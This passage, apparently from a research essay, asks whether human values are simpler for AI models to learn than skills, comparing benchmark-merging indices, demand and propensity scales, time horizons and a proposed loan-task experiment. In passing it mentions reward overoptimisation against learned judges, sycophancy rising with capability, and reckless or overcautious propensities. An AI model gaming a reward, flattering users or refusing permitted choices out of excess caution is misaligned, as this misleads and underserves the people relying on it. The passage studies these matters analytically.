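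Another form of caution is to penalise a model for moving away from its original answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the best score the model could reach. Developers can also collect fresh judgements and retrain the judge as they go. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from retraining.

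Average error and worst-case error can rank two tasks in opposite orders, as a small calculation shows. The learner gets every case of a given kind wrong until it has seen 20 examples of that kind, and right from then on. In the value task, 99% of cases are everyday ones and 1% are emergencies, which follow a different rule. In the skill task, ten kinds of case are equally common. The learner sees examples in exactly these proportions.

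| Standard | Examples for the value task | Examples for the skill task | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% error on average | About 20 | 200 | Values |
| At most 1% error on every kind of case | 2,000 | 200 | Skill |

After 20 examples, the value learner gets every emergency wrong and still meets the first standard. Millidge's point is that those 20 examples may be enough if the learner can recognise an emergency as unfamiliar and hand it to a person. But it will then be no help in emergencies, and if nobody is there to take over, doing nothing could be the worst choice. Putting the rare cases in the skill task instead would reverse both rows.

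### Bits to reach a target score

Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $s$. It can apply to anything with a scoring rule, so moral verdicts can go on this scale as easily as school maths, with the same model and unit for both. To make sure rare cases count, one could require the program to reach $s$ on every kind of case instead of on average.

The scale in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a program that took a month of computation to find counts the same as an equally short one that somebody typed in a minute. The paper also found no principled way to choose a single length and score at which a task counts as easy, so it plots the whole curve. Finally, the scale can't show whether a system pursues values as a goal.

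### An index that merges benchmarks

Item response theory began in school testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each exam is at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula is the earlier model of test scores without guessing, plus a slope $\alpha$:

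$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. If two benchmarks have $\alpha = 1$, a model that scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second has a capability one unit above the first's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second is two units harder. Another model that scores 50% on the second has a capability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. The formula predicts that this model would score 88% on the first, even though it was never tested on it.

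The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method and now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says a score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the index's five groups of benchmarks as coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, so there is no group for values. Adding a value benchmark would be easy if enough models had scores on it. ETHICS, which tests everyday moral norms, would probably fit well, because Ren and colleagues found that it ranks models much as general capability does. One could then compare its difficulty directly with that of a maths benchmark. But this would compare two sets of questions, and choosing harder dilemmas would raise the difficulty estimate for values.

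Tests of conduct would fit worse. The more capable chat models of 2024 tended to be more sycophantic, so a sycophancy test would need a negative $\alpha$, and $D$ would no longer be the capability level a model needs to do well on the test.

The deeper problem is that the index gives each model only one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second pattern, "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and maths common in Claude models.

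One could extend the formula to give each model two numbers, one for capability and one for values, but the size of a unit of values relative to a unit of capability would then be arbitrary. Multiplying every model's values score by ten and dividing the corresponding slopes by ten would leave all the predictions unchanged. The index can therefore put values and capabilities on one scale only by assuming that a single quantity underlies both.

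### Rated demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on these scales. They estimate a model's ability on each scale from how its success rate changes as the demand rises, so the estimate doesn't depend on which other models took the test. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is lower than the task demands.

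One of the scales is for understanding other minds. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle could rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The same scales can rate moral dilemmas, and the ratings would show how much knowledge and reasoning a good verdict requires.

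The scales would not show whether people share the system's verdict. A con man may have the same abilities as an honest man but different values. The scales also rate what a question demands of the system answering it, and two questions with the same rating may take very different amounts of training to master.

Zhou and colleagues say that others can extend the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have since done this. More of a capability never hurts, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average the second is worth most, at $15. A reckless system takes the third option and an overcautious one takes the first. The probability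 of success is therefore a hill instead of a rising curve:

$$P = A \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta - b_l)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u - \theta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper edges of the ideal band, $a$ sets how steep the curve's sides are, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. For a band from −3 to 1, one of their standard curves gives a system at −1 a success rate of 100%, a system at 1 about 54%, and a system at 3 about 4%. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary one for capabilities.

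In that sense, one formula covers both propensities and capabilities, and combining them predicted behaviour better than either did alone. But a propensity score doesn't measure how much a system has learned. A system at +3 for caution has not mastered more than one at 0, and it may perform worse.

The ratings are still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides scales for 28 propensities, including ten basic human values such as benevolence, security and tradition. One AI model wrote questions to fit particular bands on these scales, and another estimated the bands without seeing the intended ones. The second model got both edges of the band exactly right for 30.5% of the questions and within one level for 83.2%, on a scale with only seven levels.

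### The time a skilled person needs

Time is a useful scale because everybody understands the unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to measure a model's *time horizon*, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of this horizon rises with their capability score, which explains 85% of its variation. Their fitted line gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

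Working time is a poor scale for value tasks because it measures how long a skill takes to use, which can be very different from how long it takes to learn. Most adults need only seconds to see that inventing a death in the family to get a refund is wrong, but they took years to acquire that judgement. A grandmaster who sees the right move at a glance also took years to learn to do so.

For some value tasks, it isn't clear who counts as skilled. A widow can say in a second whether she would like company this evening, while a stranger with a doctorate in ethics could think about it for a week and still be wrong. Spending longer on a hard dilemma also may not bring people closer to agreement.

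Time works better for conduct. An evaluator could give an agent tasks of various lengths and record whether it finished each one and whether it committed any lapse that a panel would condemn. If an agent commits one lapse per 100 hours of work on average, at a constant rate, it will get through a 10-hour task without a lapse about 90% of the time and a 69-hour task half the time. Its horizon for acceptable conduct would then be 69 hours, which the evaluator could compare with its horizon for finishing the work. The two figures only make sense together, because an agent that did nothing would have an endless conduct horizon. The conduct horizon would also count a rude email and a fatal accident equally unless the panel weighted them.

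### Can the two be separated?

All four scales depend on telling value tasks from capability tasks, but the two overlap, because judging an outcome takes knowledge and planning takes a goal. Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of how well models match human preferences correlate highly with general capability. They conclude that such tests don't isolate anything specific to safety, since a developer can raise the scores just by making the model more capable.

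A system's values can also affect its score on a capability test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but is biased by age or gender. The bias leads it to produce poor schedules, which a test of scheduling would record as a lack of skill. Similarly, a system that communicates well but is reluctant to manipulate people may do badly on a test of persuasion.

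A partial solution is to supply whatever the test isn't meant to measure. For example, an evaluator can test values by listing the consequences of a dam and asking whether it should go ahead, or test planning by specifying the goal and asking for a schedule. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did something similar when they made their propensity questions very easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability.

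Some overlap between values and capabilities will remain. A system that doesn't know what thirst is can't judge a plan that leaves a town without water, even with a complete list of the plan's consequences. And no goal specifies everything, so a planner has to fill in details such as whether the builders get a day off. Values and capabilities can be separated well enough to compare particular tasks, but probably not well enough to sort everything a model has learned into one or the other.

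### A fair experiment

A fair comparison would use one pretrained model and tasks that are as similar as possible except in subject. Olmo3 would be a good choice because its training data is public, so researchers could check how much relevant text it contains. The tasks could all come from the same files, such as loan applications.

| | Judge | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Value task | Say whether a panel would approve of how the lender treated the borrower | Write a refusal letter that the panel approves of |
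| Skill task | Say whether a repayment schedule adds up | Write a schedule that adds up and fits the borrower's income |

The researchers would choose items so that the two judging tasks had the same format, the same chance of a lucky guess and the same success rate among ordinary adults. They could use Zhou and colleagues' scales to check that neither task required much more reasoning than the other. Panel members would sometimes disagree, so the value labels would be noisy. If a typical member matched the majority 85% of the time, the researchers could flip 15% of the skill labels in training to make both sets of labels equally noisy.

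In a fifth task, the model would give the verdicts of an invented society with unfamiliar rules about lending. If it learned these as easily as the panel's verdicts, its ease in learning human values would only show that it learns any code of conduct easily.

Each task would need training runs at perhaps ten budgets, with three repeats, which makes 150 runs in all. For every run, the researchers would record the length of the resulting program in bits, the number of examples and the amount of computation. The run that uses the fewest bits may not use the fewest examples, so they would draw a separate curve for each resource, based on the runs that used it best. They would plot two scores, the average over all cases and the score on the kind of case with the lowest score, including rare kinds such as a borrower who mentions suicide. Both would be rescaled so that guessing is 0 and the ceiling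 is 1.

If the value curve were above the skill curve at every budget, for all three resources and both scores, values would be simpler for that model on those tasks. But the curves might well cross. For example, the model might score 0.80 on values and 0.60 on skill with 10,000 bits, but 0.85 on values and 0.95 on skill with 10 million. Values are then simpler if the target score is 0.75, and skill is simpler if it is 0.90.

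A final stage would test whether the judges still pick good answers when they have many more to choose from, and whether caution helps. Each trained judge would pick the best of 10, 1,000 and 60,000 answers written by another copy of the model. The panel would check the chosen letters, and a program would check the chosen schedules. If the real quality of the letters peaked at a smaller number of answers than that of the schedules, the value judge would need a higher target score than the skill judge to be equally useful. The researchers could then repeat the stage with judges that may reject any answer they are unsure about, to measure how much of the loss in quality this prevents and how many good letters it rejects.

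The whole experiment would need repeating on at least one other model, because the order of values and skills could differ between models, as the order of maths and following instructions apparently did.
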